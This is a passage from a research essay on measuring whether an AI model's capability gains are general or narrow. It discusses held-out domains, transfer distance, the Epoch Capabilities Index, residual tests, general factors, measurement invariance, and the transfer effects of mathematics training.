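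Inventing a domain gives the experimenter more control. Psychologists use the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test to measure mental flexibility. The test-taker matches cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, and is told only whether each match was right. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapts the test for language models. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. The model can reread all its earlier moves, but the current rule isn't written there, so the model has to infer it from the feedback.

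An experimenter could invent something richer, such as a legal code for a fictional island, with forty rules and a hundred disputes. The answers could not be in any model's training data, but a model trained on real law would already have learned the style of reasoning. The same is true of card sorting, because psychologists have published a great deal about the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test.

Invented tasks also need calibration. On the text versions of Haznitrama and colleagues' tests, the best models already matched or exceeded the human range, which leaves little room for a gain. The answer format affected scores too. On the same generated pattern puzzles, GPT-5 scored 54.0 per cent with multiple-choice options and 60.5 per cent when it had to produce the answer itself, while Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 56.0 to 38.5 per cent. An experimenter should test the base model on an invented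 domain first and adjust the difficulty until the score has room to rise or fall.

The strictest option is to control the pretraining data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4, and tested it on stories with typos. The original stories contain essentially no typos, so we can be confident that typos were new to the model. Researchers could do the same with a subject, for example by removing all text about chess from a small model's training data.

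It is hard to filter every mention of a domain out of real text. If a corpus has a million documents that mention chess and the filter catches 99.9 per cent of them, a thousand remain. A small model may also be too weak to play chess whatever text it is trained on, in which case a score of zero would not be evidence about transfer. To check whether a model of that size can learn the game, the experimenter could train a second copy with the chess text left in.

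For most analogue experiments, the best plan is probably to hold several domains out of one training stage, write new test items for each, and add one or two invented domains. Filtered pretraining is worth the expense when the experiment tests whether a model can become competent in a subject it has never read about.

### Near and far transfer

Near transfer is transfer to tasks that closely resemble the trained one, and far transfer is transfer to tasks that share little with it. Psychologists have argued about far transfer in people for more than a century, partly because they disagree about what makes a task far. *Task, person, and experiential characteristics drive the transfer of learning* (LaFollette, Frank and colleagues, 2026) points out that a new "context" can mean a different physical place in memory research and a different type of mental operation in education research. In the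 paper's experiment, people moved between two versions of a computer game, which differed in whether the colours and sizes of objects kept their meanings.

*When and where do we apply what we learn?* (Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci, 2002) describes transfer along nine dimensions. Three concern what people transfer: the kind of skill, the kind of improvement (greater speed or accuracy, for example), and how much they have to remember and recognize for themselves to use it. The other six concern context: the subject, the physical setting, the time since learning, the purpose, the social situation, and the form of the task. Barnett and Ceci consider it misguided to estimate one effect size for far transfer because studies differ on so many dimensions at once.

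Most of these dimensions apply to language models without much change. The software around the model takes the place of the physical setting. Time since learning doesn't matter if the experimenter tests one saved version of the model, because its weights don't change over time.

As an example, take a model trained on competition mathematics. Each problem arrives as text, and the model works alone, without tools, toward a single numerical answer. The experimenter considers five test domains:

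- **Programming contests:** write a program that passes a set of hidden tests.
- **Contract law:** read a contract and decide whether one party may do something.
- **Travel planning:** use search tools to arrange a trip within a budget.
- **Card sorting:** find a hidden rule from feedback on each match.
- **Price negotiation:** bargain in conversation with a seller.

The table rates how far each is from the trained task.

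| Dimension | Programming contests | Contract law | Travel planning | Card sorting | Price negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Middle | Far | Far | No knowledge needed | Far |
| Kind of skill | Near | Middle | Middle | Middle | Far |
| Kind of improvement | Near | Near | Near | Middle | Far |
| Need to recognize that the skill applies | Near | Far | Middle | Middle | Far |
| Software setting | Near | Near | Far | Near | Near |
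| Purpose | Near | Far | Far | Middle | Far |
| Social situation | Near | Near | Near | Near | Far |
| Form of the task | Middle | Middle | Far | Far | Far |

These ratings are judgement calls, and two people should make them separately before anyone sees the results. Adding them into one distance would be a mistake, because nobody knows how much weight each dimension deserves. The profiles are more useful. A gain in programming contests would be weak evidence of breadth, since no rating in that column is far, while a gain in negotiation would be much more surprising.

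How far a domain is from the training depends on the test format as well as the subject. If the contract law questions were multiple-choice and the model had to put a letter in a box, the format would nearly match the mathematics training. A formatting habit could then raise the score, as it did on Lyu's science questions. Testing two versions of a domain that differ in one dimension can also help show what limits transfer. For example, if the model gets better at writing a single opening offer but not at bargaining over ten turns, something other than the subject is limiting the transfer.

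*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) offers a coarser scale. Local generalization means handling new cases of a known task, such as competition problems the model hasn't seen. Broad generalization means handling a whole category of related tasks, including situations the model's creators didn't foresee. For mathematics, this might include checking a research proof, building a statistical model and finding the mistake in a student's homework. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Claim 1 is about something close to extreme generalization, while programming contests would test broad generalization at most.

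Chollet also wants test tasks to be new to the developer as well as the model. If a developer hears that the experimenter plans to use card sorting and generates thousands of similar puzzles for training, the test cards will still be new to the model, but its score will partly reflect the developer's foresight. The experimenter therefore has a good reason to keep the list of domains secret until training ends.

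### Benchmark labels and distance

Benchmarks with different labels, such as "coding" and "reasoning", often rank models in similar orders, so labels alone are a weak guide for choosing domains. The research group Epoch AI sorted 17 benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, then calculated the rank correlation for each pair. This is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories.

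The difference between 0.79 and 0.68 is small. Some pairs of benchmarks may have had as few as five models in common, and with five models, swapping two neighbours in one ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.9, a drop of about the same size. Knowing that two benchmarks have different labels therefore doesn't help much in predicting how differently models will rank on them.

The correlations also reflect the models' ages, so they don't show that all these domains are close together. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. GPT-2 XL, from 2019, would score lower than Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, at both chemistry and poetry, even if training on chemistry did nothing for poetry. Developers may have improved the two separately. A correlation between models shows which scores tend to be high together, but to find out whether training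 in one domain raises scores in another, the experimenter has to train a model in the first and test it in the second.

Labels can also be wrong about what a benchmark tests. The ADeLe Team, a group of AI evaluation researchers, compared the capabilities that 14 benchmarks were supposed to measure with those they did measure. The highest overlap was 40 per cent, for SciBench. Nine benchmarks, including the law school admission test LSAT, had no overlap.

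### Measuring distance from the tasks themselves

One alternative is to compare the text of the tasks. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers behind *XDomainBench* (2026) averaged the embeddings of the prompts in each of 20 domains and used the angle between the averages as a distance. This is cheap, but it may mostly pick up subject and vocabulary. A problem about compound interest resembles other texts about banking, although solving it takes algebra. (They wanted domains that fit together, so they chose near neighbours. Someone testing for far transfer would want the opposite.)

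An experimenter could also compare the steps of reasoning that solutions require. Jeffreys divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, puts a number on this:

$$J(P,Q) = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* and *q<sub>i</sub>* are the shares of step type *i* in the two domains. In an invented example, mathematics solutions are 60 per cent calculation, 20 per cent recalled facts and 20 per cent checking. If the shares for programming are 50, 20 and 30, its divergence from mathematics is about 0.06. If the shares for law are 20, 60 and 20, the divergence is about 0.88.

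Hu and colleagues sort domains by the kind of reasoning they need. They call mathematics and programming structured, because solutions follow fixed logical steps, and law, finance and medicine unstructured, because they require more interpretation and judgement. By this classification, programming is closer to mathematics than law is. But transfer between two domains may depend on the direction, which a single distance cannot capture. In their experiments, training on knowledge-based questions helped with mathematics, but training on mathematics did not help with those questions.

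The ADeLe Team's method rates each task by how much it demands of 18 capabilities, including attention, comprehension and knowledge of various sciences. An experimenter can compare two tasks capability by capability, which keeps more information than a single distance. The ratings also help predict which tasks a model will solve. For 15 models facing unfamiliar types of task, the predictions ranked a solved item above a failed one between 73 and 85 per cent of the time, depending on the model. (Guessing would achieve 50.)

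All of these methods start from descriptions that people or other models produced, and the model under test may group tasks differently. For Power and colleagues' networks, adding modulo 96 and multiplying modulo 97 were the same task with different symbols. A similar problem arises with human learners, and the Learning Scientists' *Learner Perceived Similarity and Transfer* explains that measured transfer can depend on whether researchers use experts' categories or learners' categories.

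### Lists of abilities

A list of abilities can keep an experimenter from choosing only convenient domains. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, list ten abilities and divide them into smaller ones. They divide on-the-spot reasoning into deduction, induction, planning, understanding other people's mental states, and adapting to unstated rules, which card-sorting tasks measure. A researcher who has tested only mathematics and programming can use the list to see which abilities remain untested.

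Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a different set of ten. Eight are basic faculties, such as perception, memory and attention, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. They find that existing benchmarks leave large gaps in attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. An experimenter who relies on them will probably miss gains in these areas. They also recommend "held out" tests, meaning private questions that the system hasn't seen. This is a weaker condition than holding out a whole domain.

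The same result would give different counts under the two lists, because Hendrycks and colleagues include mathematics as one of ten abilities, while Burnell and colleagues don't treat it as a separate faculty. So "improved in four areas out of ten" means little unless the reader knows which list was used. Chollet thinks such lists, which come from research on humans, should at best inspire tests of AI.

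Testing a model on many domains also doesn't ensure that any of them are new to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that breadth in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition means covering many areas, and doesn't require transfer to novel conditions. A developer could get a high score by training a model on all ten abilities one at a time. The same paper credits the definition with fixing its areas in advance, which stops anyone from passing a system by picking only the areas where it excels. An experimenter can do the same by choosing domains from a published list before training starts.

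### Domains that should stay flat if the gain is narrow

The most informative domains are those in which a general gain predicts improvement and a narrow explanation predicts none. To find them, the experimenter has to write down the narrow explanations first. For a jump in competition mathematics, they might look like this:

| Possible narrow explanation | Test on which it predicts little or no gain |
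|---|---|
| Better arithmetic and algebra | Contract law cases without any figures |
| A habit of putting answers in boxes | The same cases with written answers, graded by people |
| Longer reasoning before each answer | Card sorting with the same limit on reasoning for both models |
| Leaked solutions in the training data | Disputes under the fictional island's legal code |

No single test rules out all four. Better arithmetic would help a model keep a trip within budget, even though travel planning looks far from mathematics. The experimenter could give both models a calculator, or use trips where cost doesn't matter. Longer reasoning may be useful almost everywhere, so it is debatable whether it counts as narrow. The experimenter should settle this before seeing the scores.

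Suppose a gain in programming contests has a probability of 0.9 if the model has improved in general and 0.8 if it has only become better at mathematics. Observing that gain multiplies the odds of a general improvement by about 1.1. If the probabilities for price negotiation are 0.6 and 0.1, a gain there multiplies the odds by 6. Researchers who want to report transfer are more likely to see a gain in programming, but programming is the worse test because the gain would probably appear even if the model had only become better at mathematics.

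The experiment should include a few domains where every hypothesis predicts no change in score. Questions about the populations of obscure villages are a good choice, since better reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. If scores on these questions rise along with all the others, the experimenter should check for leaked answers or a change in scoring before concluding that the model has become more capable in general.

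## Telling a general gain from several separate gains

Suppose a model has improved at mathematics, programming and contract law. One underlying improvement may have raised all three scores, or the developers may have trained the model on each subject separately. Both explanations can produce exactly the same scores. Statistics can show that a gain in one domain is too large to be part of a general improvement, but it is much harder to show statistically that a broad gain had a single cause.

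### One number for ability

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, condenses a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the equation behind it:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *C<sub>m</sub>* is the ability of model *m*, and *D<sub>b</sub>* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. The slope *α<sub>b</sub>* sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73 per cent and a model one unit below it scores 27 per cent. With a slope of 2, the scores are 88 and 12 per cent.

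Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, and estimated the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit them. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models tested on them, this puts two models on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. On that scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The published index uses different units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

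Ho and colleagues assume for simplicity that one number describes a model, though they don't believe it does so fully. An experimenter can also use this assumption to predict what a model's scores should look like if only general ability mattered.

### Predicting the target from the other benchmarks

The test for a narrow gain has four steps:

1. Take the difficulties and slopes from a fit to many other models.
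2. Estimate the trained model's ability from every benchmark except the target.
3. Use that ability to predict the target score.
4. Subtract the prediction from the actual score. The difference is the residual.

In a hypothetical example, developers train a model on competition mathematics, and its score rises from 27 to 75 per cent. The table shows two possible sets of results on four other benchmarks.

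| | Difficulty | Slope | Before | After, if all rise together | After, if mathematics rises alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (target) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 27% | 75% | 75% |
| Programming contests | 1.8 | 2.0 | 35% | 79% | 37% |
| Contract law | 1.4 | 1.5 | 54% | 85% | 54% |
| Travel planning | 2.2 | 1.0 | 33% | 58% | 34% |
| Card sorting | 1.6 | 1.0 | 48% | 70% | 47% |
| **Ability, from the other four** | | | 1.50 | 2.50 | 1.51 |
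| **Predicted mathematics score** | | | 27% | 73% | 27% |
| **Residual** | | | 0 points | 2 points | 48 points |

To get an ability from a score *s*, the experimenter turns the equation round:

$$C = D + \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

A law score of 85 per cent gives an estimate of 1.4 + 1.16 = 2.56. When all the scores rise together, the four estimates lie between 2.45 and 2.56 and average 2.50. (A proper fit would weight the benchmarks, but a plain average is close enough here.) The model has gained one unit of ability, which is nearly two years of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues found. The jump in mathematics is about what such a gain should produce. When mathematics rises alone, 48 points of its score remain unexplained.

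Including the target benchmark in the ability estimate can make a narrow gain look general. If the experimenter included mathematics in the second case, the estimated ability would be 1.72, and the model would appear to have made about five months of general progress, all of it from its mathematics score.

A residual should also be compared with the fit's typical error. For Ho and colleagues' fit, this is about 10 percentage points, so a residual of 48 is striking and one of 8 is not. Some models also have lasting strengths and weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. An experimenter should therefore subtract the base model's residual from the trained model's. If a model was 12 points above its prediction before training and is 14 above it afterwards,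 training accounts for only two of those points.

Benchmarks that are far too hard or too easy for a model provide almost no evidence of whether a gain is general. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 5 and a slope of 2, the same one-unit gain would raise the score from 0.1 to 0.7 per cent. Epoch AI calculates a separate index for a domain only when a model scores between 5 and 95 per cent on at least two benchmarks in that domain, which is a sensible minimum for an experiment as well.

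Ho and colleagues used a similar comparison to look for training aimed at benchmarks. They estimated models' abilities twice, once from benchmarks on which leading developers had publicly reported results and once from benchmarks on which they had not. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were only 0.12 units higher. Random splits of the benchmarks produced a gap that large about a fifth of the time, so the difference is little evidence of such training.

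A large residual is good evidence that a gain is at least partly narrow. A small residual is much weaker evidence that a gain is general, because developers could also produce the "all rise together" column by training the model on all five subjects.

### The general factor in AI models

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarize this with a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. With ten tests, one dimension would account for 100 per cent of the variation if every test ranked and spaced people identically, and about 10 per cent if the tests were unrelated.

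Scores on different tests correlate more strongly among AI models than among people. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between two tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in people. In 2026, Haznitrama and colleagues found that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

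These percentages depend heavily on the choice of tests. Most of Ilić and Gignac's tests came from MMLU, and their three measures of specialist knowledge correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were nearly one test counted three times. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that such similarity may have inflated the general factor. They had also expected four distinct abilities beneath it, but that model didn't fit, and they ended up with one additional factor for knowledge and reading.

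Other samples show more structure. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, 2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpret as comprehension, language modelling (predicting text) and reasoning. Together these accounted for 82 per cent of the variation. The fit was poor with so few models, but a second method better suited to small samples gave similar factors.

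In their results, models fine-tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at predicting text (−0.50). This counts against a single dimension of ability, because if the fine-tuning caused both differences, it raised one ability while lowering another.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for further dimensions in the data behind the index. The first dimension accounts for about half the variation, and every benchmark with a substantial weight counts positively toward it. The second is only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at operating computers and carrying out office tasks, but relatively poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models. The profile fitted the priorities of Anthropic, which makes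 Claude, though this was in 2025 and the profile may have changed.

### Correlation across models and transfer within one

A general factor comes from correlations across models, so, like the correlations between pairs of benchmarks, it can't show whether training a model in one skill improves another.

Two skills can correlate strongly across models even if training a model on one skill alone does not improve the other at all. Suppose that 80 per cent of the variation in each skill comes from how much effort developers put into a model overall, and the remaining 20 per cent is independent. The two skills will then correlate at 0.8, which is higher than the average in Ilić and Gignac's sample.

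There are good reasons to think that AI models' scores can rise together without one skill helping another. In human testing, the subjects are separate individuals from a natural population. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that developers design each AI model to improve on earlier ones. This explains the effect of release dates that Epoch AI noted in its rankings. The models also learn from overlapping collections of text, and laboratories optimize them for benchmarks they know about. Each of these factors can raise several scores at once.

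Model size is another shared cause. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size, measured by the number of weights. He proposes a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores, with some measurement error. When this model was fitted to results on a set of hard BIG-Bench tasks, the dominant factor disappeared. The model also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fit better than a method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size.

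Size doesn't explain everything, though. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated with the number of weights at only 0.54. If each test had the same correlation with size, the average correlation between tests after removing the effect of size would be:

$$\frac{0.73 - 0.54^2}{1 - 0.54^2} \approx 0.62$$

That is still high, but the number of weights is a crude measure of what went into a model. Two models of equal size can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training text and in how carefully their developers fine-tuned them, and any of these differences could account for the rest.

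The Epoch AI post describes two worlds that fit the data about equally well. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. The post treats the Claude dimension as slight evidence for the contingent world, because heavy investment in coding had not made the models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

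Yudkowsky and Pope disagree about almost the same thing. Someone who believes in a core of general intelligence thinks the world is deep, at least above some threshold. Pope argues that broader ability requires broader training data, which fits a contingent world. Neither side should cite the 66 or 75 per cent figure as support.

Krakauer's results over time give at most weak support to the contingent world. On four benchmarks, the first dimension accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64 per cent among four models from late 2024 and 2025, after reasoning models arrived. Krakauer treats this change as only suggestive. Four models can differ along at most three dimensions, so even with random scores the largest dimension would account for at least a third of the variation, and usually much more. Correlations also weaken when leading models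 all score near the top of a test, because little variation is left to correlate.

Training a model in one domain and testing it in others can distinguish a general gain from several separate gains, because the model's size stays the same throughout. Scores in the other domains should rise if the gain is general and stay flat if skills improve separately. The experimenter must also know what was in the training data, since legal problems in a dataset labelled "mathematics" would make separate gains look like a general one.

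### Practice and coaching in human tests

Psychologists face a similar problem when people take an ability test twice, because scores usually rise the second time. According to *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a review of methods for generating test questions, the average gain is 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations when the questions are the same and 0.22 to 0.23 when people get a different version. On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15, these gains are roughly six and three points.

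Nearly half of the gain therefore depends on having seen those particular questions. The part that carries over to a new version of the test may not be an increase in general ability either. *Different Perspectives on Retest Effects in the Context of Spatial Thinking* lists three possible causes of the gains: a real improvement in the ability, greater familiarity with the materials, and skills specific to the test, such as solving strategies and remembered answers. Coaching can teach the strategies. A pupil who learns that number-series questions often combine two alternating series will score higher on them, but will probably be no better at understanding a contract.

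If coaching raised the general factor, scores on uncoached tests would also rise, especially on the tests that depend most on that factor. A rise on the coached test alone is what we would expect if coaching improved only specific skills. The residual calculation applies the same reasoning to AI models.

The human studies also suggest two precautions. New questions that differ from the old ones only in surface features often produce gains almost as large as identical questions do, so changing only the names and numbers in a mathematics benchmark does not remove the advantage of having trained on it. Repetition alone also raises scores, so researchers evaluating a training programme for people often include a control group that takes the test twice without the training, as *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* explains. A language model with fixed weights learns nothing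 from taking a test, but its developers learn from the results. If they tested a model fifty times while adjusting its training, they should also give the control model fifty rounds of adjustment, aimed at a different benchmark.

### Measurement invariance

Psychologists say that a test has measurement invariance between two groups if it measures the same thing in the same way in both. People of equal ability should then get the same score on average, whichever group they belong to. A common model of a test score has three parts:

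$$\text{score} = \tau + \lambda g + \text{error}$$

Here *g* is general ability, *λ* is the number of points each unit of ability adds, and *τ* is the average score when ability is zero. A comparison of group averages is fair only if *τ* and *λ* are the same in both groups.

Suppose *τ* is 20, *λ* is 10, and both groups have an average ability of 2. Both should average 40 points. If coaching then teaches one group a trick worth 15 points, its *τ* rises to 35 and its average to 55. Someone who assumed that only ability had changed would conclude that the group's ability had risen by 1.5 units, when it hadn't changed.

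Coaching can also change *λ*. If pupils learn a trick that solves most of the questions, weak and strong pupils will both do well, and an extra unit of ability will add fewer points than before. The test then measures ability less well in the coached group, even if their scores are high.

In the invented AI example, the 48-point residual is a failure of invariance, because the model had the same estimated ability before and after training but very different mathematics scores. The experimenter therefore can't read the mathematics score as a measure of general ability, though the model may still have learned something useful.

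A benchmark's average can also hide such failures, so it helps to check individual questions. In the simplest version of the logistic model, all questions have a slope of 1, and a gain of one unit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7 on each of them. A question that the AI model used to get right 10 per cent of the time should rise to 23 per cent, one at 50 per cent should rise to 73, and one at 90 should rise to 96. If geometry questions went from 10 to 90 per cent while algebra questions stayed at 50, the average would rise, but no general gain could produce that pattern. The experimenter has to run each question many times, or group similar questions, to see it.

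### What a general score stands for

In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of what this requires. On the causal account, the ability must exist and cause the scores. On the inferential account, there must be enough evidence for the conclusions people draw from the scores. On the nomological account, which Freiesleben prefers, an ability gets its meaning from a network of expected relations to tasks and other abilities.

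Reasoning, for example, should show up in number series, logical puzzles and planning, and should go along with good working memory. A benchmark with only one type of puzzle therefore can't represent it. Freiesleben recommends drawing up the network before building any test, and starting from the theory of human abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues also used. He accepts that the network for language models may differ.

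There are signs that a test of general ability in people may not measure the same thing in AI models. Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker completes a three-by-three grid of figures, are a standard test of how well people reason about new problems. Haznitrama and colleagues gave a picture version to ten or fewer AI models and compared the scores with the models' averages on 11 standard benchmarks. The correlation was 0.09. Scores on the same puzzles had a correlation of 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, though only six models had taken both tests. The samples are tiny, and the models' poor vision may partly explain the results, but they are a reason not to assume that a test closely related to many other abilities in people is also closely related to them in AI.

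For an analogue experiment, the nomological network can be a written list of predictions. If the training improved reasoning, the list might include higher scores on logical puzzles and travel planning, and no change in knowledge of obscure villages. A result that matches most of the list supports the claim that reasoning improved, in the nomological account's sense. Showing that a model has a core of general intelligence would take more evidence, because Yudkowsky's claim is causal: the core is machinery that makes a mind good at many things. Freiesleben thinks such claims are hard to defend for language models on present evidence. Studies of networks' internal workings might eventually supply that evidence, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition, but Freiesleben notes that so far they have mostly explained narrow behaviours.

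### How large and how sudden, without a unit

Claim 1b is about abrupt gains, and calling a gain abrupt seems to require a scale for comparing the sizes of gains. On an interval scale such as Celsius, a step of one unit always means the same amount, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that AI capability has no interval scale.

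Suppose a model scores 50, 73 and 88 per cent on a benchmark at three equally spaced points in its training. The table expresses the same results in three ways.

| Scale | First | Second | Third | Apparent progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | 50 | 73 | 88 | Slowing |
| Ability in the logistic model, relative to difficulty (slope 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | Steady |
| Odds of a correct answer | 1.0 | 2.7 | 7.3 | Accelerating |

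All three scales rank the results in the same order, and the data don't establish any of them as the true measure of ability. Epoch AI describes its index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that the size of each step comes from the choice of a logistic curve. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line with a floor and a ceiling instead, and it fitted their data equally well.

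Lewis considers the choice of curve a minor problem in practice and worries more that benchmarks change along with the models. Ho and colleagues found that the progress of the best models sped up around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But many benchmarks from that period concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, at which the new reasoning models were especially good. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. The index can distinguish faster progress from sharper tests only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, which he doubts.

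A second measure appears to confirm the acceleration. The evaluation group METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. But Lewis points out that METR's test joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones, and that the speed-up begins near the join, so both measures may share the same flaw. He calls his evidence for this explanation of the index "far from conclusive", and a real acceleration would look much the same.

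Automatic detection doesn't help much either. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it still reported an acceleration 38 per cent of the time. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would multiply the odds that one had occurred by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. That would raise a probability of 30 per cent to 53 per cent.

Lewis's argument weakens any claim that depends on the shape of a curve, including the claim that a model's general ability "took off" at some point in training. But changing the scale can't turn a rise in score into a fall or move a gain to a different day, so an experimenter can still show that ten domains improved in the same week, as claim 1a requires. The residual test also still works, because it uses some scores to predict another. Stretching the ability axis would change the intermediate ability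 values but leave the predicted score essentially the same.

Even abruptness can be measured without an interval scale, by comparing how long different runs take to cover the same range of scores. Suppose that earlier training runs took 20,000 steps to go from 30 to 60 per cent on a fixed law test, and a new run takes 500. The new run covered that range forty times as fast, and rescaling the scores doesn't change this, because the start and end points are the same in both cases. The same comparison doesn't work between different ranges within one run. If the new run took 20,000 steps to go from 10 to 30 per cent, those steps can't be compared with the 500 it took to go from 30 to 60, because nobody knows which range represents the larger gain in ability.

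If a model's score rises by 40 points in mathematics and 5 in law, it hasn't necessarily improved eight times as much at mathematics. Epoch AI's domain indexes offer a better comparison because they match each result to the general level at which a model would typically achieve it. A model with a mathematics index of 160 does as well at mathematics as expected for a general index of 160. An experimenter could similarly report that a model's law score rose from the level typical of GPT-4 to the level typical of GPT-5, which readers can interpret without knowing how far apart those levels are.

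## How far training on one skill improves others

Training a model on one subject often improves its performance on others without anything resembling a sharp left turn. An experimenter needs to know the usual effect of mathematics training on law scores before calling a five-point rise remarkable. Several groups measured such effects in 2025 and 2026 by training each copy of a model on a single domain and testing it on many.

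### Mathematics training by two methods

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of the Qwen3-14B base model on 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. The other learned by imitating correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Both copies then took four mathematics tests, four other reasoning tests, and four tests that need little reasoning.

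| Test | Base model | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 60.4% | 87.8% | 85.0% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 27.9% | 33.8% | 25.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
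| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7% | 74.0% | 38.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7% | 40.7% | 2.3% |

The reinforcement-learning copy improved on all twelve tests. The imitation copy gained nearly as much in mathematics (22 points on average, against 26), but it lost about 25 points on the tests that need little reasoning. Huan and colleagues think this is because reinforcement learning changes a model less. When they asked the models for a resignation email, the reinforcement-learning copy ranked only 14 tokens differently from the base model, compared with 158 for the imitation copy. Many of the 158 were words like "Wait" and "Hmm", which suit a mathematical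 solution better than a resignation email.

Training a model to imitate its own answers may not harm its other skills. In *ROSS* (2026), a newer Qwen model trained on its own correct mathematics answers improved on all three tests of programming and instruction following.

### A ratio with a low baseline

Huan and colleagues summarize transfer in one number, the Transferability Index. For each test, they divide the gain by the base model's score. They average these relative gains within each group of tests, and then divide the result by the average for mathematics:

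$$\text{TI}_{\text{other}} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average of } \dfrac{\text{new}-\text{old}}{\text{old}} \text{ over the other reasoning tests}}{\text{average of } \dfrac{\text{new}-\text{old}}{\text{old}} \text{ over the mathematics tests}}$$

An index of 100 means the other tests improved by the same proportion as mathematics, and a negative index means they got worse.

For the reinforcement-learning copy, the relative gains on the four mathematics tests are 328, 309, 45 and 21 per cent, which average 176. On the other reasoning tests they are 35 per cent for science, 37 for programming, 511 for planning and 7 for medicine, an average of 148. The index is therefore about 84. (The paper gives 79.6, probably by mistake, since the same formula reproduces its figure of 29.3 for the tests that need little reasoning.)

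The index of 84, which suggests that almost all of the improvement in mathematics carried over, depends heavily on one benchmark. ACPBench, where the base model scored only 10.7 per cent, accounts for 87 per cent of the relative gains in its group. Without it, the index is about 15.

The results are less extreme when measured in percentage points. The average gain was 26 points in mathematics, 21 in other reasoning and 8 on the remaining tests. Leaving out ACPBench reduces the average gain in other reasoning from 21 points to 9.5, a large drop but much smaller than the fall from 84 to 15.

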